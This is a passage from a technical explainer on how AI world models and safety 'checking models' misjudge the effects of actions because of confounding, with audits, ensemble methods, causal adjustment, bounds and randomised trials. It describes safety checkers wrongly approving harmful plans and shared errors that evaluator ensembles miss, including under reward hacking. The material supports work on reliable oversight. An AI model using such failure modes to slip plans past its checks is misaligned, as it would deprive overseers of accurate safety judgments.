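Vakalis's main result concerns Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and three saved versions of LeWorldModel, which learns to predict video without information about the task. The audit used 96 groups of situations, each with three starting states and six contrasting motor commands. The quantity studied was the speed of the robot's torso five steps later. Vakalis then repeated the audit with five versions of another model, PreJEPA, and with LeWorldModel on Finger Spin, a task in which a robot finger spins a hinged object.

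The scores below are R² values, which compare the predictions' squared errors with those of a constant guess. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than the guess score 0. A score of −3.36 means the squared errors are more than four times the guess's.

| Task and model | Reading the current quantity | Reading the real effect | Predicting the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel | 0.579 to 0.609 | 0.127 to 0.198 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
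| Cheetah, PreJEPA | passed | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel | 0.539 to 0.555 | 0.733 to 0.789 | −0.869, 0.287 and 0.367 |

On Cheetah, all three versions of LeWorldModel passed both gates, yet their predicted effects were worse than assuming no effect. The readout scored low on the real effect, recovering only a small part of it. But all three versions also did reliably worse than the real-endpoint baseline, which uses the same readout.

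The models did respond to the action, and the overall change they predicted in the latent state pointed in much the same direction as the real change, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89 (1 means the same direction). But the part of the predicted change that bears on torso speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A test that compared whole latent states would have made these models look fairly good.

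PreJEPA failed less badly. It predicted effects close to zero, so it was about as good as assuming that the actions did nothing, but all five versions were still worse than the real-endpoint baseline. On Finger Spin, one LeWorldModel run was worse than assuming no effect and the other two were better, although the three runs differed only in their random starting point. A developer therefore can't assume that a test result for one trained copy of a model holds for another.

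The audit can also be inconclusive. On another set of Cheetah situations, the same LeWorldModel versions failed the second gate, so Vakalis drew no conclusion about their predictions. In a separate audit of three copies of TD-MPC2, a world model that learns from rewards, none of the main tests passed the gates.

Vakalis also used a coarser measure, *operator error*, which is the error in predicted task measurements after a series of actions, without the gates. Among five sizes of TD-MPC2, the total reward earned on Cheetah fell as operator error rose, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Reward prediction error stayed small and nearly flat, between 0.03 and 0.09. The largest model was among the best at predicting rewards but had the worst operator error, and its performance collapsed. Developers who monitored only its reward predictions would have had no warning. However, the correlation comes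 from five related models on one task, and Vakalis treats it as a reason to check further, not as a rule for choosing models.

Training a model on the task did not prevent operator error. On Cheetah, TD-MPC2, which was trained on the task, had more than twice the operator error of LeWorldModel, which learned without rewards. But LeWorldModel failed the gated audit more severely than any other model, so a low operator error, which is a coarser measure, can't replace that audit.

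The gated results cover two tasks, with one quantity per task and a horizon of five steps. They do not show how common such failures are among world models, or that choosing models by this audit would lead to better plans. Vakalis surveyed 32 systems for the study, and only the PreJEPA family met all the original inclusion criteria.

Most importantly for causal Goodhart, the audit measures errors in a model's predicted action effects but does not show whether confounding caused them. A model can also get an action's effect wrong because it had too little data or learned the physics badly. To show that confounding was responsible, researchers would have to remove it and see whether the error went away, as Ashton did by making the air pressure visible in the barometer problem.

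### The audit applied to the machine alarm

In the plant, reviewers could silence a random half of the 900 machines with sounding alarms. To avoid injuries, they would keep operators away and count accidents that would have hurt someone. Over the month, they should find about 40 accidents among the 450 machines they left alone and about 80 among the 450 they silenced. With only 50 machines in each group, they would expect four or five accidents among those left alone and nine among those silenced, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

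The checking model outputs a chance of harm, so reviewers can compare its predictions with the accident counts directly. With similar experiments for two other actions, they would find these changes in the chance of harm, in percentage points:

| Action | Predicted effect | Real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Silence alarms that are sounding | −4.5 | +8.9 |
| Make quiet alarms sound | +4.5 | −1.8 |
| Maintain neglected machines | −3.2 | −11.0 |

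For both alarm actions, the model gets the direction of the effect wrong and does worse than assuming no effect. For maintenance, it gets the direction right and does better than that baseline, although it underestimates the benefit. If the reviewers had tested only maintenance, they might have concluded that the model's estimates were conservative but sound.

Vakalis's gates help locate the fault. The model passes the first gate because it gives the right rates of harm for machines as the reviewers find them, but it fails the second. When the reviewers silence an alarm and give the model the real end state, a quiet alarm, it returns a rate of 4.5 per cent, while the true rate for these machines is 17.9 per cent. The model correctly predicts that silencing an alarm makes it quiet but infers too low a rate of harm from the quiet alarm, so better forecasts of the alarm would not help.

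Suppose the developers then add a vibration sensor that reliably shows a machine's condition. Silencing the alarm doesn't change the vibration, so the new model can pass both gates by estimating the risk from the vibration. But quiet alarms and low vibration went together in the log. If the model has learned to predict one from the other, it may forecast that silencing the alarm will also reduce the vibration, and approve the plan. Like LeWorldModel on Cheetah, it would read real states correctly but predict the effects of actions wrongly, and only the final comparison would reveal the error.

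### Reversing a correlation from training

Reviewers can also test the model without intervening on the machines, by assembling a test set in which the indicator goes with the opposite outcome from the one in training. For example, they could inspect a much larger fleet and pick 1,000 well-maintained machines, of which only 20 per cent have quiet alarms, and 1,000 neglected ones, of which 90 per cent do. Harm would then occur in 16.5 per cent of the machines with quiet alarms and 2 per cent of those with sounding alarms. The checking model would still predict 4.5 and 9 per cent respectively, which shows that it relies on a correlation that need not hold.

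Resani and Shi ran a test of this kind on a simulated block-pushing task. They added irrelevant variables that had a 0.95 correlation with the contact position in training, then reversed the correlation at test time. They also added noise to the useful inputs, which made the models more likely to rely on the irrelevant ones. Prediction error rose to 2.9 times its usual level in an ordinary model and to 3.1 times in a model that restricted how effects could pass between objects.

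However, the second model's error in predicting the *effect* of an action barely changed, at 1.02 times its usual size. An effect is the difference between the predictions with and without the action, so a mistake that appears equally in both cancels out. This model would still be unsafe for a check like the plant's, which compares the predicted level of harm with a 5 per cent limit. Reviewers therefore need to measure errors in both the level and the effect.

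Reviewers can also give the model the same state and action twice, changing only a variable that should not matter. Any difference between the two predicted effects must come from that variable. Resani and Shi call the second version a *context twin*. This check needs no experiment on real machines, but reviewers must know that the variable is irrelevant.

Correlation reversal has a similar limit, because reviewers can reverse only a correlation they have thought of. Building the plant's test set required knowing that maintenance mattered and being able to inspect it. A matched intervention requires less knowledge. Reviewers who silence alarms at random will find the extra accidents even if they don't know why quiet alarms used to correlate with safety.

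### Whether disagreement between models gives a warning

Experiments are expensive, so developers would like to identify unreliable predictions using the models alone. A common method is to train several models, called an *ensemble*, on the same records and distrust predictions on which they disagree.

Vakalis tested this with the five PreJEPA models. In situations typical of a robot performing the task, which were close to the training data, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678. In situations produced by random actions, it was 0.027, indistinguishable from zero. Unfamiliar starting states and unfamiliar actions both weakened the relation. A plan that forces an indicator may lead far from the training data, where disagreement did not rank errors well.

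Combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data helped slightly for PreJEPA. But when Vakalis applied the same formula to two other kinds of model, it ranked errors slightly worse than disagreement alone in both.

Disagreement can also fade during a long prediction. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied world models of the type used in Dreamer on four simulated tasks, and trained five extra predictors for each model to measure disagreement. When a prediction started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to normal levels, while the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. There were signs that the imagined states were drifting towards familiar ones. The models also overestimated the rewards their plans would earn.

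Neither study tested for confounding, which would probably give even less warning. Suppose the plant's developers train five models, each on a different month's log. Each model estimates the harm rate for quiet alarms from about 1,100 machines, so its estimate will typically be within about 0.6 percentage points of 4.5 per cent. With a hundred times as many machines, that margin would shrink to about 0.06 points. The models would agree more closely on 4.5 per cent, but the true rate after silencing every alarm would still be 10.5 per cent. Measuring distance from the training data would not help either, because the models can't distinguish a silenced alarm from the many quiet ones in the log.

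Disagreement between the models mainly detects a lack of data. *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models* (2020) uses it this way and explicitly assumes that there is no hidden confounding. For instance, if the developers recorded the position of the silencing switch but it never moved in the log, the models might well disagree about what happens when it moves.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives a formula that shows why shared errors are hard to detect. It concerns groups of AI judges that score answers, but the same reasoning applies to any ensemble. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two judges, and no other systematic differences, then their expected disagreement is

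σ² × (J − 1)/J × (1 − ρ)

As ρ approaches 1, the judges' disagreement approaches zero, however large their errors are. Detecting such a shared error requires an outside reference or further assumptions in addition to the judges' scores. A matched intervention can provide that reference for a checking model.

Disagreement may still be useful for deciding what to test first. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied AI models that stand in for human users and found that disagreement predicted fairly well which estimated differences were wrong, with an AUC of 0.87. But the models shared many errors. Among the differences that the study could resolve, 63.7 per cent of the estimates were invalid, and referring the 20 per cent with the most disagreement to humans reduced this only to 54.8 per cent.

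A different kind of ensemble could warn of confounding. Pace and colleagues train models that all fit the same records but make different assumptions about the hidden cause, then measure how much their predictions for a new way of acting differ. They call this difference *delphic uncertainty* and show that it can remain even with unlimited data. In the plant, one model might assume that noisy alarms distract operators, and another that an unrecorded condition affects both alarms and harm. Both would fit the log, but they could predict 4.5 and 10.5 per cent for the plan to silence every alarm. The method can fail if none of the models is close to reality, and Pace and colleagues train only a limited set. Even a correct warning shows only that the log is compatible with both predictions, and the developers would need causal knowledge or an experiment to choose between them.

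## Estimating a plan's effect from records and a known causal graph

Developers who can't run an experiment can sometimes still work out a plan's effect by combining their records with causal knowledge. Many causal models of a plant will fit the same records. Causal knowledge, such as the fact that silencing an alarm repairs nothing, excludes some of them. The plan's effect is identifiable if all the remaining models give the same value for it. Otherwise, the developers can at best find a range in which the effect lies.

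### Two worlds with the same records

In *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, Yu (2026) constructs two worlds that produce the same distribution of records. In both, a hidden variable Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A demonstrator sees Z and always picks the action A that matches it. The records contain A and the outcome Y, where 1 means success, but omit Z. The action causes the outcome in world 1, so Y = A, while the hidden variable causes it in world 2, so Y = Z.

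| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of records with A = 0, Y = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share of records with A = 1, Y = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| P(Y = 1 given A = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| P(Y = 1 given do(A = 1)) | 1 | 1/2 |

A model trained on either set of records will learn that action 1 always succeeds. A planner that takes action 1 every time will always succeed in world 1 but only half the time in world 2, because success there still depends on Z.

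Both actions are common in these records, so poor coverage is not the problem. Yu gives a separate example of poor coverage, in which the demonstrator never takes action 1. The records then fit both a world where action 1 always succeeds and one where it always fails.

Yu also calculates how far a planner can fall short of the best choice in such a case. Suppose action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, action 1 gives 1 in one world and 0 in the other, and the demonstrator only took action 0. A planner that takes action 1 with probability p falls short by (1 − p)/2 in the first world and p/2 in the second. The larger shortfall is at least 1/4 for any p. A planner that copies the demonstrator can fall short by 1/2. Trying action 1 once would show which world the planner is in.

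Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their causal hierarchy theorem that such ambiguity is the normal case. The theorem covers all structural causal models over a given set of recorded variables, with any hidden influences on them. For a particular true model, doing *collapses* to seeing if every other model with the same observational probabilities also has the same interventional ones, so that records alone would answer every question about interventions. Imagining collapses to doing if every model that agrees with the true one on all interventions also agrees with it on all counterfactuals. The set of models for which either collapse occurs has measure zero.

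The levels almost always stay distinct. "Measure zero" means that if someone drew a causal model at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models, the probability of drawing one with a collapse would be 0. Collapses between doing and imagining can still exist, for example in models without any randomness. Seeing and doing never collapse, because for every causal model there is another with the same observational probabilities and different interventional ones. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) states the same result. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to models that describe a detailed system in coarser terms, as most checking models do.

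The theorem compares exact probabilities, as if the records were unlimited, so more records of the same kind can't settle the question. Yu notes that a larger neural network can't make up for missing interventions or unrecorded confounders either.

Some causal questions can still be answered from records, despite the theorem. The theorem places no restriction on the possible models, but a causal graph excludes most of them because each missing arrow rules out a direct influence. Bareinboim and colleagues show that if the graph is right and contains no hidden common causes, every interventional prediction is identifiable from the records.

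### Adjusting for a recorded common cause

A *back-door path* connects an action to an outcome but begins with an arrow that points into the action. In the machine-alarm example, where a checking model predicts harm from quiet alarms, such a path runs from the alarm back to maintenance and on to harm. *Back-door adjustment* removes its influence. It compares cases that have the same value of a recorded variable, then averages the results over the whole population:

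P(harm | do(quiet)) = Σ P(m) × P(harm | quiet, m)

The sum runs over the values m of maintenance. If the plant's log records maintenance, it supplies every number in the formula. Half the machines are well maintained and half are neglected, and when alarms are quiet, their rates of harm are 1 per cent and 20 per cent respectively. The formula then gives the true rate of 10.5 per cent, which the developers can find without silencing any alarms.

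Adjustment can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In an invented medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74 per cent of patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32 per cent of those who did not. But doctors mostly gave the drug to patients with high blood pressure, which occurred only in people with natural resistance to the disease. After adjustment for blood pressure, the survival rate is 25 per cent if everyone takes the drug and 40 per cent if nobody does.

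These calculations need the graph but no equation for how strongly one variable affects another. Models that leave this strength unspecified are called nonparametric, and *The Foundations of Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2010) uses them as the basis of a general method for defining, estimating and testing causal claims.

Back-door adjustment fails if a back-door path stays open. For example, careful operators might both keep alarms quiet and avoid accidents. If the log omits who operated each machine, adjusting for maintenance will not remove the part of the correlation that comes from operators. Errors in the log also leave some of the correlation in place. If the log gives the wrong maintenance condition for a random tenth of the machines, the adjusted estimate drops from 10.5 to 7.6 per cent. If it is wrong for a third of them, the estimate drops to 4.9 per cent, which is below the checker's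 5 per cent limit, so the plan to silence every alarm passes.

Adjusting for more variables can also make the estimate worse. A sounding alarm in this plant prevents harm by bringing a technician. If the developers adjust for technicians' visits as well as maintenance, they compare only machines with the same maintenance and visits, which hides the alarm's effect. They then estimate that silencing the alarms would leave the rate of harm at its present 6.5 per cent. The graph shows the mistake, because the visit lies on the path from the alarm to harm.

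### When a planner's model omits what the agent saw

The person or system whose actions were recorded often had information that is unavailable to the model trained on those records. In *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration of how this affects planning. They studied *partial models*, which predict only some of what an agent will observe, such as its rewards, because predicting every image would take too much computation. The game-playing system MuZero uses a partial model.

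In their example, an agent that visits a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability, and either hugs it or runs away. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly loses 0.5, and running away earns nothing. An agent that hugged whatever it met would earn 0.25 on average. Suppose the records come from an agent that could see the bear and usually hugged only the teddy. A partial model that leaves out the bear will learn that a hug in the forest earns almost 1. If the agent could stay at home and earn 0.6, a planner using this model would send it to the forest, where even perfect choices earn only 0.5 on average.

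The bear influences both the action and the reward, so it is a hidden common cause if the model omits it, even though the agent saw the bear every time. Rezende and colleagues conclude that a model is confounded whenever the agent acts on information about the environment that the model lacks.

The error grows with the skill of the recorded agent. The model gives the correct value of 0.25 for a hug if the agent chose at random, but 0.85 if the agent chose correctly 90 per cent of the time, because 90 per cent of its hugs then went to teddies. Rezende and colleagues found the same pattern across 500 randomly generated ways of acting, with the model's estimates becoming unrealistically optimistic as the recorded behaviour improved. Records of expert operators may therefore be especially misleading about what would happen if somebody else took the same actions.

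Their repair is a form of back-door adjustment. What the agent sees can influence its action only through its own decision, so developers can block the path by recording a step in that decision. A simple choice is the *intended action*, which the agent selects before a random process occasionally replaces it with another. The model learns how often each intention occurs and what reward follows each combination of intention and action. Without the random replacements, the model would have no data on agents that intended to run but hugged the bear instead.

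Suppose the agent always intends the right action. A hug then earns 1 if the agent intended to hug and −0.5 if it intended to run, so the repaired model correctly values hugging every time at 0.25. The planner can also consider following the agent's intention each time, which earns 0.5. The agent stays at home because that earns 0.6, more than either plan.

Rezende and colleagues tested the repair on records from an agent that visited the forest half the time and chose correctly there with probability 0.9. Across 50 runs, agents trained inside the ordinary partial model earned less than 0.6 on average but expected more, while those trained inside the repaired model earned the full 0.6 and predicted their reward correctly. In a small version of *Pac-Man*, agents that planned with the ordinary model also earned visibly less than agents that planned with the repaired one.

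The repair covers changes in how the agent chooses its actions, but not other changes to the environment. It also requires access to the agent's decision process. Developers have this access to agents they built, but a plant's log seldom contains what each technician intended, and technicians don't replace their decisions at random.

### Ways around an unrecorded common cause

If nobody recorded maintenance, the developers can't adjust for it. They may still be able to identify the plan's effect by *front-door adjustment*, which uses a variable on the path between the alarm and harm.

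Suppose the log shows which machines a technician visited. Technicians visited three-quarters of the machines with sounding alarms and, on routine rounds, a quarter of those with quiet alarms. Neglected machines caused harm 25 per cent of the time without a visit and 5 per cent with one, which fits the averages of 20 and 10 per cent in the original example. The log, which omits maintenance, then gives these rates of harm:

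| Alarm | No visit | Visit |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 5.4% | 1.7% |
| Sounding | 22.3% | 4.6% |

The developers first estimate how a visit affects harm. Maintenance confounds this relation only through the alarm, so they can adjust for the alarm. Quiet alarms make up 55 per cent of the total and sounding ones 45 per cent. The weighted average is 13 per cent for machines without a visit and 3 per cent for machines with one. If somebody silences every alarm, technicians will visit only a quarter of the machines, so:

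P(harm | do(quiet)) = 0.75 × 13% + 0.25 × 3% = 10.5%

In general, with v for whether a technician visited and a for the recorded state of the alarm:

P(harm | do(quiet)) = Σ P(v | quiet) × [Σ P(a) × P(harm | a, v)]

The outer sum runs over v and the inner sum over a. The method requires that the alarm affects harm only by changing visits. It fails if, for example, a sounding alarm also makes operators step back from the machine. It also requires that no hidden variable affects both visits and either the alarm or harm. This condition fails if technicians visit a machine because it looks rusty, since neglect then influences visits directly. The log must also include machines with and without visits for both states of the alarm.

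An *instrumental variable* offers another route. It is something that changes the action but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose the alarm supplier fitted another 2,000 machines, no better or worse maintained, with alarms from a faulty batch. A loose wire in this batch silences a random half of the alarms that would otherwise sound. The share of quiet alarms is then 77.5 per cent instead of 55, and the rate of harm is 8.5 per cent instead of 6.5. The developers divide the change in harm by the change in quiet alarms:

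(8.5% − 6.5%) / (77.5% − 55%) = 0.089

Silencing a sounding alarm thus raises the chance of harm by 8.9 percentage points. Sounding alarms make up 45 per cent of the total in the original plant, so silencing them all would raise its rate of harm from 6.5 to 10.5 per cent.

This calculation is valid only if the faulty batch affects harm through the alarms alone, which would not be true if the loose wire also disabled the emergency stop. The batch must also have no common cause with harm. If the supplier had sent it to somewhat older workshops, where 55 per cent of machines were neglected instead of 50, the formula would give 13.3 percentage points instead of 8.9. The error is large because the formula divides by a small change in quiet alarms, which magnifies any other difference between the groups.

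Even a valid instrument measures the effect only for the cases it changes. Here the wire fault silences a random half of the sounding alarms, so the result applies to all sounding alarms. If the wire failed only in damp rooms, the developers would learn the effect only for machines in damp rooms. They also need to know that the fault never makes a quiet alarm sound, because otherwise the formula would mix the effect of silencing alarms with the effect of setting them off.

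### Bounds when the effect is not identifiable

If the log contains only alarms and harm, and the developers have no instrument, they can't recover the figure of 10.5 per cent, but they can calculate a range that must contain it.

Silencing every alarm changes nothing at the 1,100 machines whose alarms were already quiet, so the 49 cases of harm there remain. The log has no information about what the other 900 machines would do with their alarms silenced. At one extreme none of them would cause harm, and at the other all of them would. The total therefore lies between 49 and 949 cases among 2,000 machines. Writing P(harm, quiet) for the share of all machines that had a quiet alarm and caused harm:

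P(harm, quiet) ≤ P(harm | do(quiet)) ≤ P(harm, quiet) + P(sounding)

2.45% ≤ P(harm | do(quiet)) ≤ 47.45%

These bounds hold even if there are hidden common causes. They require only that a naturally quiet alarm and a silenced one have the same effect, and that silencing one machine's alarm doesn't affect another machine. The width of the range equals the share of machines whose alarms the plan changes, here 45 per cent, and collecting more records doesn't narrow it.

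Without further assumptions, no method can narrow the range. Bareinboim and colleagues give two causal models that have the same graph and produce the same records, but the probability of an outcome after an intervention is 1/8 in one and 5/8 in the other. The same calculation on their example gives exactly these two values as its bounds.

The checker's limit of 5 per cent falls inside the range for the plant, so the bounds alone do not show whether the plan meets the limit, although a cautious checker could refuse it because of the upper bound. Under the modest assumption that silencing an alarm never prevents harm, the 900 machines will cause at least the 81 cases they cause now. The lower bound then rises to 130 cases, or 6.5 per cent, which is above the limit, so the plan fails. If the engineers also know that even the worst machines cause harm at most 25 per cent of the time, the upper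 bound falls to 13.7 per cent.

This assumption has to come from knowledge of the plant. It is false in the earlier example of a plant whose alarms distract the operators, where the true rate after silencing is 4.5 per cent, below the supposed lower bound.

When developers are unsure of an assumption, they can use *sensitivity analysis*, which expresses the assumption as a number and shows how the answer changes with it. Let k be the danger of the machines with sounding alarms, once silenced, relative to that of the machines whose alarms were already quiet. Then:

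P(harm | do(quiet)) = 2.45% + 45% × k × 4.45%

| k | Rate of harm after silencing every alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% |
| 1.27 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 6.5% |
| 4 | 10.5% |

The original checking model in effect assumes that k is 1, meaning that the two groups would be equally dangerous if their alarms were quiet. The plan fails if k is above about 1.27, and the true value in the plant is about 4. The developers can ask whether the machines with sounding alarms might be 27 per cent more dangerous than the others, which is easier to judge than whether an unknown confounder exists.

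A single inspection could help them judge it. Suppose inspectors find that 8 in 9 machines whose alarms are sounding are neglected, compared with 2 in 11 of those whose alarms are quiet. If maintenance is the only important difference between the groups, k exceeds 1.27 when neglect multiplies the risk of harm by more than about 1.4. An engineer who thinks neglect at least doubles the risk should therefore reject the plan. In the example, neglect multiplies the risk by 20.

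The narrower range depends on the limits the developers place on k. If they assume without good evidence that k can't exceed 1.2, the plan will pass their analysis.

### Causal knowledge from text

A checking model built on a large language model can also get causal information from its training text, which includes textbooks, repair manuals and reports of randomised trials. It may therefore correctly predict that silencing an alarm won't repair anything, even if the plant's log has no record of anyone silencing one. People learn most of their science this way too, by reading about experiments that others performed.

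This is a good reply to the claim that a model trained without acting can't know the effects of actions. The causal hierarchy theorem restricts what can be inferred from observational records alone, but a trial report describes an intervention. A manual can also supply the graph that back-door adjustment needs, or the assumption that silencing an alarm never prevents harm. In the plant, that assumption alone raises the lower bound above the limit, so a language model that supplied it could stop the plan.

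The reply has some experimental support. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, cites 2023 work by Lampinen and colleagues in which agents learned from purely passive data how to find causes. With verbal explanations, they generalised even from perfectly confounded data. However, these agents could intervene when tested, and a checker that must judge a plan in advance can't.

General knowledge is not enough to identify local facts. A checker may learn from a manual that alarms prompt repairs and that noise can distract operators, but not which effect is stronger in this plant or what share of its machines are neglected. Trial results have the same limit. In a trial at a plant like the one in the example, silencing a sounding alarm would add 8.9 percentage points to the risk. In a plant that had dismissed its technicians, silencing it would add nothing, because nobody would respond to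 the alarm anyway. To apply the trial's result to another plant, a checker must know whether that plant still has its technicians.

It can also be hard to tell how a language model arrived at a causal claim. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) calls such models an "attractive, yet imperfect" source of knowledge, partly because a model may be reciting a memorised, published causal graph. A good score on well-known graphs would then reveal little about the model's reliability for an unpublished plant. The word "intervention" can also mislead. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of text-based causal tasks, notes that it uses the word in a textual sense, which differs from changing the process that generates the data. Success on such tasks does not show that a model can predict P(harm | do(quiet)).

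*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) claims to prove that common ways of training and prompting language models limit how well they can distinguish causal graphs that produce similar observational data. It proposes asking a language model simple questions, such as whether one variable would change if someone set another, and combining the answers in a separate program. This may make better use of what the model learned. But the answers come from the model, not from experiments, so they can't supply a local fact missing from its training.

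Even a model with the right causal evidence may not use it when a correlation points the other way. Xun trained small transformer models, the type of network behind language models, on artificial worlds described in numbers. In each of 50 test worlds, a hidden common cause made two variables negatively correlated, although raising one actually raised the other. The models had to predict the effect of setting the first variable from four records, and Xun compared models trained and tested with different kinds of record:

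| Records given to the model | Right direction | Little or no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four observational | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Two observational, two interventional | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Four interventional | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The four errors in the last row are about what random variation in the records would cause. Adding four interventional records to the observational ones did not fix the mixed-record model's errors. When Xun removed the observational records, the same model predicted the right direction in 7 of the 9 worlds scored. It had therefore learned to use interventional evidence but tended not to use it when observational records were present. Models with 0.93 billion parameters showed a similar gap. They got the direction wrong 31.8 per cent of the time with mixed records and 6 per cent with interventional ones.

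These models are far smaller than current language models and did not learn from ordinary text, so the error rates may not carry over. But a checker that reads a plant's log alongside a trial report faces a similar conflict. Developers could test how the checker handles it by asking it to predict the plan's effect twice, once with the log and once without. If adding the log reverses the predicted direction of the effect, they should find out whether the checker has learned something specific to the plant or has copied a confounded correlation.

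## Learning a plan's effect from interventions

Developers who can carry out an action themselves can randomly choose which machines receive it, then compare the results. They don't need to know what confounds their records, as they would if they adjusted logged data, but they must either act on real machines or build a simulator that responds as those machines would.

### Why a coin toss removes a hidden common cause

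Maintenance is the hidden common cause in the machine-alarm example. Suppose a coin toss decides, for each of the 2,000 machines, whether its alarm stays quiet or sounds for the next month. Maintenance still affects accidents but no longer affects the alarm. On the causal graph, the coin toss removes every existing arrow into the alarm, as the do-operator does.

About 1,000 alarms will be quiet, and about half of those machines will be well maintained, as in the whole plant. Harm occurs at about 5 of the 500 well-maintained machines and 100 of the 500 neglected ones, or 10.5 per cent overall. Among the machines with sounding alarms, harm occurs at about 5 well-maintained machines and 50 neglected ones, or 5.5 per cent overall. The developers get these correct interventional predictions by counting harms in each group, without recording maintenance. Because the coin sets the alarms, their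 state is also unrelated to careful operators, damp rooms or anything else that nobody wrote down.

The two groups balance only approximately. With 1,000 machines in each, the quiet group will contain between about 478 and 522 neglected machines in 95 per cent of trials. In a trial with only 20 machines, half of them neglected, one of the two groups of ten would get at least seven of the neglected machines about 18 per cent of the time.

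A randomised trial can still mislead if one machine's treatment affects another. When half the alarms are quiet, technicians have fewer calls and may reach the other machines sooner, so the alarms that sound look more effective than they would be if every alarm sounded. Developers could reduce this problem by randomising whole workshops instead of single machines.

### Small random changes to ordinary decisions

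Full randomisation ignores everything the operators know. A milder method lets them act as usual but replaces a share σ of their decisions with random ones:

P(action | state) = (1 − σ) × P(operator's choice | state) + σ × P(random choice)

Suppose again that technicians silence only alarms they know to be false, here the 100 sounding on well-maintained machines. Harm then follows 1 per cent of silencings, against 17.9 per cent if they silenced all 900 sounding alarms. If a coin flip instead decides a tenth of the cases, technicians will silence about 95 alarms on well-maintained machines and 40 on neglected ones, and harm will follow 6.6 per cent of silencings. That is closer to 17.9 per cent but still far too low, because most silencings still depend on what the technicians know.

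The developers can get the right answer by recording which decisions were made by coin flip. Coin flips silence about 45 alarms, and harm follows at about 8 of the machines concerned, or 17.9 per cent. Without that record, the developers would have to randomise far more decisions. Even at a σ of 0.5, the estimate from all silencings together would be only 14.8 per cent.

In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh (2026) tested such variations on simulated agents that have to cooperate. In one task they open two doors in order, in another they navigate without colliding, and in a third they pass each other in a corridor with a single recess. The hidden common cause is the agents' intentions, which coordinate their actions but do not appear in the records. Ghosh trained the world models on demonstrations with σ between 0.01 and 0.99.

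As σ rose, the causal graphs recovered from the demonstrations became more accurate in all three tasks. Predictions for agents that had switched to acting adversarially also improved, and in the navigation task their errors fell by up to two orders of magnitude. Part of the benefit comes from the demonstrations covering more situations. Ghosh gives the example of noughts and crosses, where two players who follow the best strategy always draw, so their games never include the positions that follow a mistake.

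Models with better graphs tended to make better predictions (rank correlation 0.62), but the graphs were not the cause. Raising σ improved both, and the correlation disappeared when Ghosh compared models trained at the same σ. A model without a graph predicted as well as one with a graph when both used the same data. A developer who improved the graph without collecting better data would therefore have gained little.

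The exceptions included a stretched version of the two-door layout, where agents saw only part of their surroundings. There, the model with a graph had about half the error of the one without. Deliberately corrupting the graph raised the median error in every group of environments, by a factor of between 1.16 and 17.9.

Ghosh also proves that the effect of one agent's action is identifiable from such records, by averaging over the other agents' actions. The proof assumes that hidden intentions affect the outcome only through the agents' actions. This may be true of players in a game, but maintenance affects accidents directly, so the plant's developers could not rely on this result.

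Random actions can also break up the cooperation that a model needs to observe, most visibly in the corridor task. In a robotic or safety-critical system, they would disturb equipment whose failures can hurt people. Ghosh advises against using uniform random actions outside simulation without a separate safety layer.

### Two runs from one saved state

A simulator allows a more precise comparison. Developers can save its complete state, run it forward with the action, then restore the state and run it again with a reference action, such as doing nothing:

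effect = outcome with the action − outcome with the reference action

The two runs share their starting point and random events, so only the action can explain a difference between them. Sharing random events also reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose the developers had an accurate simulator of the 900 machines with sounding alarms. If they silenced the alarms in a random half of 900 runs, their estimate of the 8.9-point rise in harm would typically be off by about 2.3 points. If they used the 900 runs as 450 pairs instead, it would be off by about 1.3 points, provided that silencing never prevented an accident. An unpaired trial would need almost three times as many runs for the same precision.

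Do-JEPA, the method of Resani and Shi, trains a world model on such pairs. The model predicts both outcomes, and a penalty called the *effect loss* applies to any gap between the predicted difference and the true one. Their main control model trains on the same runs from both branches, but as separate examples that are never compared. Any advantage Do-JEPA has over this control in predicting effects therefore cannot come from the extra data.

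Relative to the control, the errors changed as follows:

| Setting | Error in predicted effects | Error in predicted outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Block pushing, existing model trained further | 28.4% lower | 39.7% lower |
| Robot finger, trained from scratch, changed mass and friction | about 20% lower | 51–52% higher |
| Robot finger, trained model trained further | 8–13% lower | between 4% lower and 2% higher |
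| Block pushing, fixed image representation, full method | 6.5% higher | 9.3% higher |

The 28.4 per cent reduction was measured in the model's latent state. Resani and Shi also converted the predicted effects into movements of the block, to measure the error physically. Among models trained and tested on natural sequences of actions, the effect loss reduced this physical error by 13.5 per cent. The remaining error was 10 to 12 pixels, compared with 19.7 pixels for a prediction that the block never moves.

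The effect loss made predictions for natural sequences about 6 per cent worse when the training pairs came from an artificial mix of movements towards and away from the block. Developers should therefore train on actions that resemble those in the plans they want to check.

The rise of about half in outcome error is serious for a checking model, which must estimate the level of harm accurately as well as the plan's effect. Adding the effect loss to an already trained model avoided most of this rise. When the model was trained from scratch, reducing the weight of the effect loss to a quarter cut the rise from about 52 to 10 per cent and kept part of the benefit.

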